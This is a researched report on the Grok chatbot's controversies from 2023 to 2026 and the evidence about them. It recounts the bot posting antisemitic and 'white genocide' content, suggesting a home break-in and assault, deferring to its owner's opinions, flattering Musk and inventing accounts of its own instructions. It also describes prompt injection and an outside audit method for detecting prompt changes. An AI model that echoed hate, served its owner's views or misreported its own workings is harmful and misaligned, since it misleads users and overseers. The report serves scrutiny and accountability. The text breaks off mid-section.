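# Grok, the chatbot on X: its behaviour controversies and the evidence about them, 2023 to 2026

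## What Grok is and how it produces a reply on X

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on the social network X in November 2023. Grok is also the name of the family of language models behind the chatbot. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. People can use Grok in its own app, on its website and in Tesla cars, but it is most visible on X. Anyone who types "@grok" in a post there can get a public answer from Grok's own automated account. Much of the controversy about Grok began with those answers.

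### Origins, versions and owners

Grok began with Musk's objections to ChatGPT. He had helped found OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he worried OpenAI was training its chatbot to be "politically correct", and that he planned to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT. Three months later, when he announced xAI, he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous". xAI ultimately named its chatbot Grok, after a verb from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that means to understand something deeply.

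xAI's launch post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), has a lighter tone. The company had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science fiction series, and promised "a bit of wit", "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other systems turn down. The post also listed more serious aims, including tools useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views". Musk's own posts that week leaned towards comedy, and Fortune (2023) quoted one in which Grok met a request for a cocaine recipe with mock helpfulness. These aims conflict, because a joke that pleases one reader can misinform another who takes it as a serious answer.

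xAI's main selling point was live access to posts on X, which Musk called "a massive advantage over other models". The company was candid about the limits of that. Even with search tools, it wrote in the launch post, the model "can still generate false or contradictory information".

The chatbot ran on Grok-1 at launch. Grok 2 followed in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, one day after the bot posted antisemitic remarks on X. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Musk and his team did not mention the remarks in their hour-long demonstration. Releases came faster in 2026, and the company changed its marketing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it presented Grok 4.5, in July, as a tool for coding and office work more than as a consumer chatbot, though Musk still described it as "maximally truth-seeking". Grok 4.7, released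 on 21 September 2026, was the newest version in early December. Its successor was then rumoured to be due on 9 December, but Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, found no confirmation from the company.

xAI, which develops Grok, merged with X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the combined firm in February 2026. The AI business changed its name to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Most of the disputed events happened while it was called xAI, so this report uses that name throughout.

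### One question, from tag to published reply

In a hypothetical example, someone posts on X in late October, "Reminder, the clocks go back tonight," and a second user replies, "@grok is this right?" A correct answer to even this harmless question depends on the date and the country, and the question includes neither.

The account's reply will come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Training text often mentions clock changes, so the weights will reflect the usual rules that clocks go back on the last Sunday of October in the European Union and the first Sunday of November in most of the United States. The model could still give a wrong answer if a country stopped changing its clocks after training ended, or if American text was so common in the training data that the model defaults to the American date.

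SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists the stages that followed the model's initial training on bulk text: a supplemental run on selected data, then fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. xAI used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the worked examples for fine-tuning, and used other model-based checks to remove bad ones. A habit of the older model could therefore pass to the newer one if the checks missed it. Only xAI can alter the weights of the model that runs on X, and it cannot do so overnight. Even at its 2026 pace, the company's main releases from July to September came five or six weeks apart.

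The version of Grok that replies when users tag it on X may differ from the one in the news. In June 2026, while Grok 4.5 was in private testing, a model one third its size was handling Grok's traffic on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

xAI's software puts a system prompt before the user's words, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each message. The company began publishing its prompts in May 2025, including a separate one for users who tag Grok in a post. The Verge's article *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quoted a line from that prompt: "You are extremely skeptical." For the clock question, a line like that might lead Grok to doubt a true reminder, and a line asking for wit might produce a joke where the user wanted a yes. The prompt is the quickest part of the system to fix or break, because xAI's staff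 can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and one changed sentence can affect replies on every subject. Outsiders can read the published copy, but it may differ from the text in use because xAI updated it by hand, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in July 2025. In September 2026 the company's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, by then under the name SpaceXAI, showed no change to the prompts since 18 November 2025.

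The thread comes next. The model needs the original reminder to know what "this" refers to. The rest of the thread may also be included, such as a sarcastic reply, a confident post from a stranger who has the wrong weekend, or a line written to make the model treat it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. xAI decides how much of the thread to include, but its contents depend on who is posting.

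The model may also need current information, which it gets through retrieval. Software searches X and the web and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. This can help with the clock question, since a government page with this year's date would settle it. But retrieval can also lead to a wrong answer, because X will be full of reminders that night, including jokes, reposts from last year and posts from other countries. xAI controls the search tool and how results are ranked, but millions of users supply the material, and readers of the reply may never learn which posts went into it.

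The model then writes its answer one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. xAI set it to a low 0.1 for a mathematics exam that it gave Grok-1 and its rivals at launch. At higher settings, two people who ask the same question in the same minute can get conflicting replies, so a single screenshot is little evidence of how often the bot would have answered that way.

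Before a reply is posted, an operator can run the draft through a filter, a separate check that blocks certain content. A loose filter lets abuse through, and a crude one might block harmless sentences. xAI can tighten or relax such a filter at any time. Outsiders can't easily examine this step, because the filter need not appear in a published prompt or in model weights.

Finally, the reply is posted under the name @grok, visible to anyone who reads the thread. xAI can delete it, but the person who asked cannot. Because the same group owns X, xAI can also suspend the account. Deletion may come too late, because later searches can find the published reply and later threads can quote it. This kind of feedback has already caused trouble. In a July 2025 statement that Willison quoted, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about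 the bot's earlier behaviour.

Several of these inputs would have been different if the second user had asked Grok the clock question in the private app. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese reproduction of the prompts from May 2025, has one set of instructions for the chat assistant and another for the bot on X. The chat version allows for memory of the user's earlier conversations and for uploaded files. A private chat also contains no remarks from strangers, and a user who gets a vague answer can name the country and ask again. On X, most readers see one short post and scroll on. A researcher who tests the app and gets a good answer about the clocks therefore learns little about what the public account told that thread.

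### The two releases of weights

Of these ingredients, the weights are the hardest for outsiders to guess, and xAI has twice released some publicly. On 17 March 2024, it released the weights and architecture of Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence (*Open Release of Grok-1*, 2024). The licence lets anyone use and change them, and sell what they build, with few conditions.

Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, or weights. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which parts of the network have eight parallel versions, called experts, each with its own weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small routing component picks two of the experts. About a quarter of the weights, some 79 billion, are therefore active for each token, so the model needs less computation than its full size suggests. According to xAI's accompanying instructions, the network has 64 layers and can take in at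 most 8,192 tokens at a time.

The stage of training that the file comes from matters most for questions about behaviour. xAI released the raw base model as it stood in October 2023, at the end of pre-training and before any fine-tuning for dialogue. The file therefore lacks the later training that turned the model into the chatbot released to users that November.

Outsiders with enough hardware could still study the released model. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, put the download at 318 gigabytes and estimated that running it would take about as much graphics memory. In *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, described running it on eight high-end graphics processors. It was so slow that they tested only three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice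 exam. Grok-1 scored 39.6 per cent in high school mathematics, 41 per cent in college mathematics and 44 per cent in global facts. Mixtral, an open model with less than a sixth of the parameters, scored higher on the last two. xAI had advertised 73 per cent for the whole exam, but three subjects out of dozens are too few to confirm or refute that figure.

The same team fed Grok-1 the opening words of passages that tend to draw out abuse, and scored its continuations with an automatic toxicity rater. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, against 0.222 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 0.378 for Mixtral. Asif and colleagues wondered whether Grok-1's level was intentional, since xAI advertised Grok as having a "rebellious streak". That is doubtful, because Mixtral scored slightly worse without any such branding and, as the team cautioned, the OpenAI models had been through later training that often aims to reduce toxicity.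 The test is better evidence about base models than about the character xAI wanted for Grok.

The 2024 download of Grok-1 also cannot help anyone rerun a notorious reply from 2025. That would require the weights of the model then in service, that day's system prompt, the thread, the search results and the temperature setting, none of which the download contains. It also does not show what Grok-1 was trained on, since xAI described the training data only as "a large amount of text data".

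The second release came in August 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported Musk's announcement that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was now open source and that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, describes about 500 gigabytes of files that need eight graphics processors. This time the company supplied a finished chat model that gives its name as Grok when asked. This makes it much more useful than the first release for studying how the chatbot behaved in 2024, although researchers still lack the prompts, threads and search results from that time.

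The terms are stricter than before. Under the November 2025 licence, xAI (2025) can revoke permission, commercial users must follow the company's usage policy, and nobody may use the model or its outputs to train another general-purpose model. Users must also provide their own filters and human oversight, which do not come with the weights. The model is "open source" only in a loose sense. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) lists no training data, training code or paper, and notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not recognise the licence.

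Outsiders also cannot compare the base model and finished chatbot of any one Grok model, because xAI released only the base model of Grok-1 and only the finished chatbot of Grok 2.5. With both, researchers could put the same questions to each and see what xAI's later training had changed. Researchers studying the 2025 incidents would most want Grok 3, because its name is on the chat prompt that xAI published that May. The six months Musk gave for releasing Grok 3 ended in February 2026, but it was still proprietary late that year.

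## What xAI said went wrong in 2025, and what its published instructions show

Without the weights of Grok 3, anyone studying what went wrong in 2025 has to rely mainly on the explanations xAI and Musk gave and the instructions xAI wrote for Grok. The company began publishing those instructions only in May, after the second incident. For the first incident, users got the instructions by asking the chatbot.

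### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 3, X users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that it was real. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". By his account, Musk was not involved.

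There is little doubt about the line, since the users' copies match the company's account. What happened next is less clear. Grok had been naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, but in tests that April it no longer did so, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might be using other controls, such as further training. When someone called for openness about those too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Grok may not have softened its answers consistently, because in May the news agency AFP quoted a recent reply in which it leaned towards Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation.

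### 14 May: "white genocide"

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's account on X began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. One user asked how many times the streaming service HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then moved on to the supposed genocide and an anti-apartheid song, "Kill the Boer". Others got similar replies after asking about a baseball player's pay, a wrestling match or a picture of a dog. When users complained that this was off topic, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again. This went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many of the replies were then deleted.

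xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May it announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* listed what xAI promised in response. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

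xAI's explanation fits the behaviour well, since a bad line in the system prompt can affect answers to unrelated questions, such as one about HBO and one about a dog. A hostile thread or a poor search result would be more likely to affect only some answers. But xAI did not say who had made the change or why, and it described the instruction without quoting it. Many people suspected Musk because he often shares claims that white South Africans face persecution, and he posted several more the day after the incident. Nothing xAI released confirms or rules out his involvement.

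Some users asked Grok for the missing information. It told one of them that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address "white genocide", according to an AFP report published by SpaceDaily, *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). But when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, Grok answered no. It also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the instruction.

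None of this is strong evidence. A language model can copy out its system prompt, because the prompt is part of its input, and the February case shows that such a copy can be accurate. But it can also invent a prompt just as fluently, and it cannot identify who edited the real one unless that information is in its input. Once an incident is in the news, Grok's searches return users' theories about it, which Grok can repeat as fact. In August, after X briefly suspended Grok's account, Grok gave conflicting reasons for the suspension, according to The Standard's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025).

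In a second episode, on 15 May, Grok attributed the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust to "mainstream" sources and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reproduces a reply from the next day in which Grok blamed the unauthorised change. Futurism collected other replies. In one, Grok called its answer "nuanced, not skeptical". In another, it claimed that xAI had blamed a rogue employee, though the company's statement did not identify anyone.

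As of 19 May, xAI had not said whether the Holocaust reply came from the same change. The Decoder thought it might have been a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly called for doubt about "mainstream narratives", but that wording came from Grok itself. The approved prompt that xAI published that week could also have caused the reply, because it told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer to mainstream authority or media. If it did, restoring that prompt would not have fixed the problem.

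### 8 July: "MechaHitler"

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference. According to PolitiFact, the company added two instructions to Grok's published prompt over the holiday weekend. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and was not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated.

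On 8 July, Grok's account posted antisemitic remarks for hours. Many were about an account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently a fake made to provoke people, which had celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok pointed out the surname and added "every damn time", which it then said referred to Jewish names among left-wing activists. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the matter, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain. According to Jewish Insider, it gave detailed suggestions for breaking into one X user's home and sexually assaulting him.

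xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time and deleted many of the posts. That night the @grok account announced that the company had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a new or tighter filter on outgoing replies.

Grok had also insulted foreign politicians. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission after Grok abused Polish leaders, and The Listener quoted some of Grok's vulgar remarks about the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Turkey blocked Grok content after the chatbot insulted President Erdogan. Maginative (2025) reported that Turkey blocked some of the content, while Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* reported that it blocked all of it. US officials dropped a planned federal purchase of Grok.

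xAI's full explanation came late on Friday 11 July, with an apology for "horrific behavior". At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, it said, an update to software "upstream" of the bot had accidentally added a set of old instructions to its prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours. The company then ran what engineers call ablations: removing parts of a system to see which of them cause an effect. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) printed the three instructions it blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the response, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to put matching the thread, hate speech included, ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

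### How well the July explanation holds up

Parts of this account are believable. xAI listed all the old instructions, and one of them, "You are extremely skeptical", also appears in the prompt it had published in May, so the list seems related to the bot's earlier instructions. The company also said that no other service built on its models was affected, and users reported at the time that the private chatbot was behaving normally. A fault in the software around the public bot would produce that pattern.

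Outsiders could not check the most important line, the one about offending the politically correct. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. The company's story could still be true, since leftover code might well sit outside the public files. But the line's absence means that two months after xAI promised to publish its prompts, the bot was running on text the public could not see.

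A bigger problem is that the 16-hour bug cannot explain replies Grok gave on 6 July, the day before the faulty update. Grok told users that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios, and linked this to "progressive ideologies" in films. The new published instructions might explain those replies, or some other part of the improvement Musk had announced on 4 July, which xAI did not describe in its apology.

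In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", and involved no changes to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. That may be true, but it only addresses what changed that night. The lawmakers had asked why anyone should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns already in the training data and weights. The programmer Ian Bicking made a similar point in a comment Willison quoted, saying that a small prompt edit does not push other companies' models into Nazism. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions and threads to several models, but it reported no such comparison.

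Musk's explanations do not fully match the company's. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Later, PC Gamer reported, he blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it. On 12 July, within hours of xAI's assurance that the fault was independent of the language model, he wrote that hours of work on the prompt had not solved the problem, and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". That is hard to reconcile with Lim's account, in which the model was sound and stray code caused the fault, though it does not directly contradict it, because Musk was describing the general difficulty of steering Grok between "woke" answers and Hitler.

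Users did bait Grok, as with the question about a 20th-century figure. Companies had known about this danger since 2016, when Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler in less than a day. But Engadget noted that some of Grok's Nazi references came without prompting. In the exchange Maginative described, a user had only asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, and Grok added the remark about the surname. Other posts in the thread may have set the tone, which would fit xAI's account that Grok was echoing users' posts. Because so many posts were deleted, nobody outside the company can now count how many replies echoed a user.

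### The "politically incorrect" line

xAI did not include the weekend's "politically incorrect" instruction among its three culprits, although many observers had blamed it first. Its history is confusing. A New York Times timeline, summarised in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, has xAI adding it by 6 July. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that the change came on Monday, which was the 7th. xAI removed the line on 8 July as the scandal grew.

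Grok 4, released the next day, had a similar permission in its own prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* reports that after the apology the line was back in the published instructions, now requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The Times dates the restoration to 15 July. The dates may conflict because xAI keeps separate prompts for different models and for the bot on X, and reporters were not always looking at the same one.

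xAI added the line deliberately, removed it under pressure and restored it within about a week. Restoring it was defensible if the company's ablation experiments correctly showed that the line was harmless without the old code. But xAI did not publish the experiments, so readers cannot check them. The Times and others separately tested how far such lines shifted Grok's politics.

### Why May's safeguards did not stop July

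xAI had designed its May safeguards to stop an employee from quietly editing the prompt. In July, by its own account, the prompt changed because a software update added text to it. A check on prompt edits could miss that completely, and so could anyone reading the public files, which xAI updated by hand.

The company said it also tested the whole bot before releasing changes, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Either the July update skipped those tests or they failed to catch the problem. That month, members of Congress asked xAI what testing it completed before updates and whether it had followed a different process in May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Replying to a separate letter from House members, Lim described "extensive evaluations" before any update and new testing since.

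The monitoring team xAI had promised should have stopped the bad replies, whatever caused them. The update went live at 11 p.m. and xAI says it noticed bad replies "on the morning of July 8", but the bot kept running until mid-afternoon. Safeguards against unauthorised changes would not have applied to the "politically incorrect" line, because the company had approved it.

### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

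Within two days of Grok 4's release on 9 July, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. In *Grok* (2025), Willison described seeing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and its log included a search of X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 64 citations in one answer on the same conflict, 54 of them about Musk. TechCrunch got similar results on other subjects, including immigration.

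The published prompt did not mention Musk, and it called for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison guessed that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treats his views as a guide to its own. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives details that support this. Grok did not consult Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. When the question about whom to support began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources and tables of arguments for and against.

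xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second new instruction told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, which dealt with the surname problem.

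This is the best-supported of the year's explanations. Several people reproduced the behaviour, and they could see the searches themselves instead of relying on Grok's account of why it ran them. xAI also admitted that the prompt change was a temporary fix. In a note added two days earlier, it called the habit undesirable in a "truth-seeking AI" and said "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

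### November: praise for Musk, and a French investigation

On 20 November 2025, users shared replies in which Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and placed him among the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions designed to draw out a bad answer. Some users were plainly competing for the silliest reply. But asking Grok to compare two people is not very adversarial, and events in July had already shown that a model could give Musk special weight without being instructed to. A fair test would repeat each question many times, with Musk's name and then with someone else's. The screenshots can't replace such a test, because people chose the funny ones to share.

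The same month, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. French ministers reported the post to prosecutors, and the Paris prosecutor's office added it to an existing investigation of X. Six months earlier, Grok had attributed another reply about the Holocaust to a rogue edit, so that edit cannot be the only cause of such answers.

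By xAI's account, the failures came at different steps: people changed the prompt without approval in February and May, software changed it by accident in July, and Grok 4's own reasoning led it to look up Musk. Musk blamed users for the November failure, but no public evidence identifies the step that failed. Publishing the prompts would have helped most in February and May, before xAI began publishing them. In July, the public prompt repository contained neither the sentence xAI blamed nor an instruction to look up Musk, though it recorded the repairs to Grok 4. It records no repair for the November failure, because the last change to the public prompts that year came on 18 November, two days before the flattery spread.

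## What tests and samples of Grok's replies found

xAI's public prompts show what the company told Grok to do, but not how much a given line changed its answers. Measuring that requires asking Grok the same questions under different prompts and comparing the results, which The New York Times did in September 2025.

### Political answers under successive prompts

The Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters sent them to Grok through the API, which programmers use to build Grok into their own software, and applied the system prompts xAI had used at various points. The Decoder explained that this effectively recreated older versions of the bot. According to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the study examined thousands of answers, so the reporters must have asked each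 question many times. Repeating the questions matters because Grok's answers vary by chance.

By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Times saw the leftward moves as a sign of how hard it may be for Musk to alter Grok, in a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought the answers closer to neutral.

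These figures show which way the answers moved, not where they ended up. An answer that moves right from a left-wing starting point may land in the middle. By the Times's dates, the "politically incorrect" line was missing from the prompt from 8 to 15 July. If the reporters tested the prompt in force on 11 July, something other than that line must have shifted the answers, perhaps the instruction to treat viewpoints in the media as biased.

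The prompt seems to be the main cause. The Decoder reported that "Unprompted Grok", a business version that runs without the instructions xAI writes for the public bot, gave more neutral answers. One episode also links a change directly to Musk. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, the bot answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was unhappy with this and said he would "fix that by morning". The bot's new answer was low fertility rates, which matches Musk's own view. Chance is an unlikely explanation because Musk announced the change in advance, but one question is very little evidence about Grok's politics in general.

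### Conspiracy theories and "Fun Mode"

In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues put scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories to Grok and six other chatbots (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025). Five of the theories were old, such as the claim that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks, and four came from that year's news, such as the claim that Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election. The questions imitated those of a "casually curious" user. Some were neutral, and others assumed the theory was true, as in "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

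The chatbots included Grok-2 Mini twice, in its ordinary mode and in "Fun Mode", which xAI described as edgy. Researchers marked each reply, apparently about 630 in all, for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts or presented it as one of two reasonable sides. Two coders agreed closely on most features, but less closely on whether a reply showed disapproval.

Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, most consistently gave facts and reliable sources. Google's Gemini refused to answer 36 questions. In its ordinary mode, Grok-2 Mini often corrected the conspiracy theories but also tended to treat them as one side of a debate. Fun Mode did this more often and also made light of the subject. Asked whether Trump had rigged the election, it joked about burnt toast and called the truth "elusive". In one reply about 9/11, Grok said it had debunked the theory, then listed websites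 that promote it. The paper attributes the opening passage of that reply to the ordinary mode in one place and to Fun Mode in another, so it is unclear which mode recommended the sites.

Fun Mode probably worked through added instructions, since users could still turn it on by typing a request after xAI removed the button in December 2024. If so, the comparison shows that asking the same model for humour made it less accurate. Even in Fun Mode, though, Grok did not present false claims of Israeli involvement in 9/11 as a reasonable position. Eight months later a newer version of Grok was praising Hitler on X, so good results from one version are weak evidence of how the next will behave.

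### Detecting a change of prompt from outside

Both of those tests depended on people judging the answers. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tried a statistical method that could show when a company has changed its chatbot's instructions, even if the company keeps them secret. They adapted it from a test for stolen prompts.

An auditor asks a chatbot the same questions several times on two occasions. Software converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The auditor averages the vectors from each occasion to get μ₁ and μ₂, then calculates their cosine similarity:

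s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

The similarity equals 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and is lower when they diverge. To check whether a low value could be due to chance, the auditor pools the answers to each question, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates the similarity. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a similarity no higher than the original. A p-value under 0.05 counts as a change.

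For Grok 4, Kröger and Barkett compared xAI's published prompt with a copy to which they had added a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 comparisons that involved the altered prompt and none of the 13 in which the prompt stayed the same. But all 37 involved the same fairly blunt edit, and because Kröger and Barkett wrote the bias themselves, the result does not measure Grok's own leanings. They could not use the altered prompt from the "white genocide" incident because xAI never released it.

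The method is also so sensitive that even spelling mistakes in a prompt can trigger it, and on X a change in the day's news might too. It does not show which way the answers have moved, so it would work best as a signal that someone should read them.

### Agreement with fact-checkers

Grok 4 is the newest model in these tests, though xAI has released several since. Research published in 2026 can still concern much older versions. *Fact-check?* (2026) summarises a 2026 study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, released in February 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time.

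The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3 per cent of the time, so on this measure Grok was nearly as close to a professional as another professional would be. The posts may have been hard to judge. Other researchers have quoted 54.5 per cent, apparently from the same study, as a sign of Grok's uncertain accuracy, but without the human comparison that figure makes Grok look worse than the evidence justifies.

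### What people ask @grok

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) gathered a random sample of 169,137 pairs of real users' prompts and Grok's replies from X between 7 March and 28 May 2025. They used another language model to sort the prompts by purpose, and two research assistants checked 500 of them.

General requests for information made up 36.6 per cent of the prompts, requests to check whether something was true 17.8 per cent, debate 12.5 per cent, humour 9.9 per cent and harassment 0.4 per cent. Politics was the most common topic, and more than half the prompts were in languages other than English. About three quarters of the users appeared only once.

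Grok typically replied within three minutes, and the median reply got 44 views and no likes. Most of its mistakes would therefore reach few people, unless someone shared a screenshot. But Grok was often the first to comment on a doubtful post. X also has Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. For 85.7 per cent of the posts that eventually received a note rated helpful, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared.

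The sample covers 14 May, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", but the incident isn't visible in the results because Bobek and colleagues report totals for the whole period. They labelled the topics of prompts and replies separately, so someone with the data could look for a day when questions about sport drew answers about politics. That search might find little, because xAI deleted many of those replies and the study excludes any prompt-reply pair with a missing post.

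### Toxic replies, and the posts that disappeared

In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered a larger collection of 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. They found that users often asked Grok to settle political arguments, on subjects from Nigerian elections to vaccine safety. Grok's posts drew 37.5 per cent fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversation.

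An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, as toxic. Most were obscene or casually rude. In many cases the user had asked Grok to play a character, or had sworn at it and it swore back. One user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words.

The classifier found no threats and no "identity attacks", its category for abuse of groups such as Jews. This is hard to reconcile with what Grok posted on 8 July. Sampling may partly explain the discrepancy, because the team collected about 150 conversations per six hours that month, half its usual rate. At that rate, the 16 hours in which xAI says the old instructions were active would supply only about 400 conversations. The classifier also reported an identity attack only when its confidence was at least 90 per cent, and it could easily miss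 a coded remark such as "every damn time".

Deleted posts can also make the measured rate of toxic replies too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot posts 100,000 replies in a month and 500 of them are toxic, a rate of 0.5 per cent. The company deletes 400 of the toxic replies, and 1,000 harmless ones disappear for other reasons. A researcher who later collects the remaining 98,600 replies finds 100 toxic ones and reports a rate of 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the true figure. A larger sample would not correct this, because the deleted replies can no longer be collected.

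Migliarini and colleagues therefore call their rate a conservative lower bound. This is reasonable if xAI removes toxic replies more often than harmless ones, but a classifier that labels friendly swearing as abuse would inflate the rate.

### Which sources Grok cites

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, studied chats that users chose to share from five companies' chatbots. The 14,415 Grok conversations came from Grok's website, not from public replies on X, and date from December 2024 to October 2025. About 57 per cent included sources. Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia, its next most common source, 12,507 times. Perplexity, another chatbot in the study, cited English Wikipedia most, followed by the discussion site Reddit.

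Retrieval from X can therefore affect Grok's answers even in private chats. The counts do not measure how reliable the cited posts were, since a post might come from a news agency or be an anonymous joke.

Yan and colleagues also rated 3.7 per cent of Grok's messages as toxic, about 40 times the rate in @GrokSet. The two rates are hard to compare, because they counted any message the classifier scored above 0.1, while @GrokSet used thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Yan and colleagues' comparison between companies is more useful, as it found that all five chatbots' replies were more toxic in conversations where the user was more toxic. Matching a user's tone is therefore not unique to Grok.

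### How many sexualised images Grok made

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs posted on X. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

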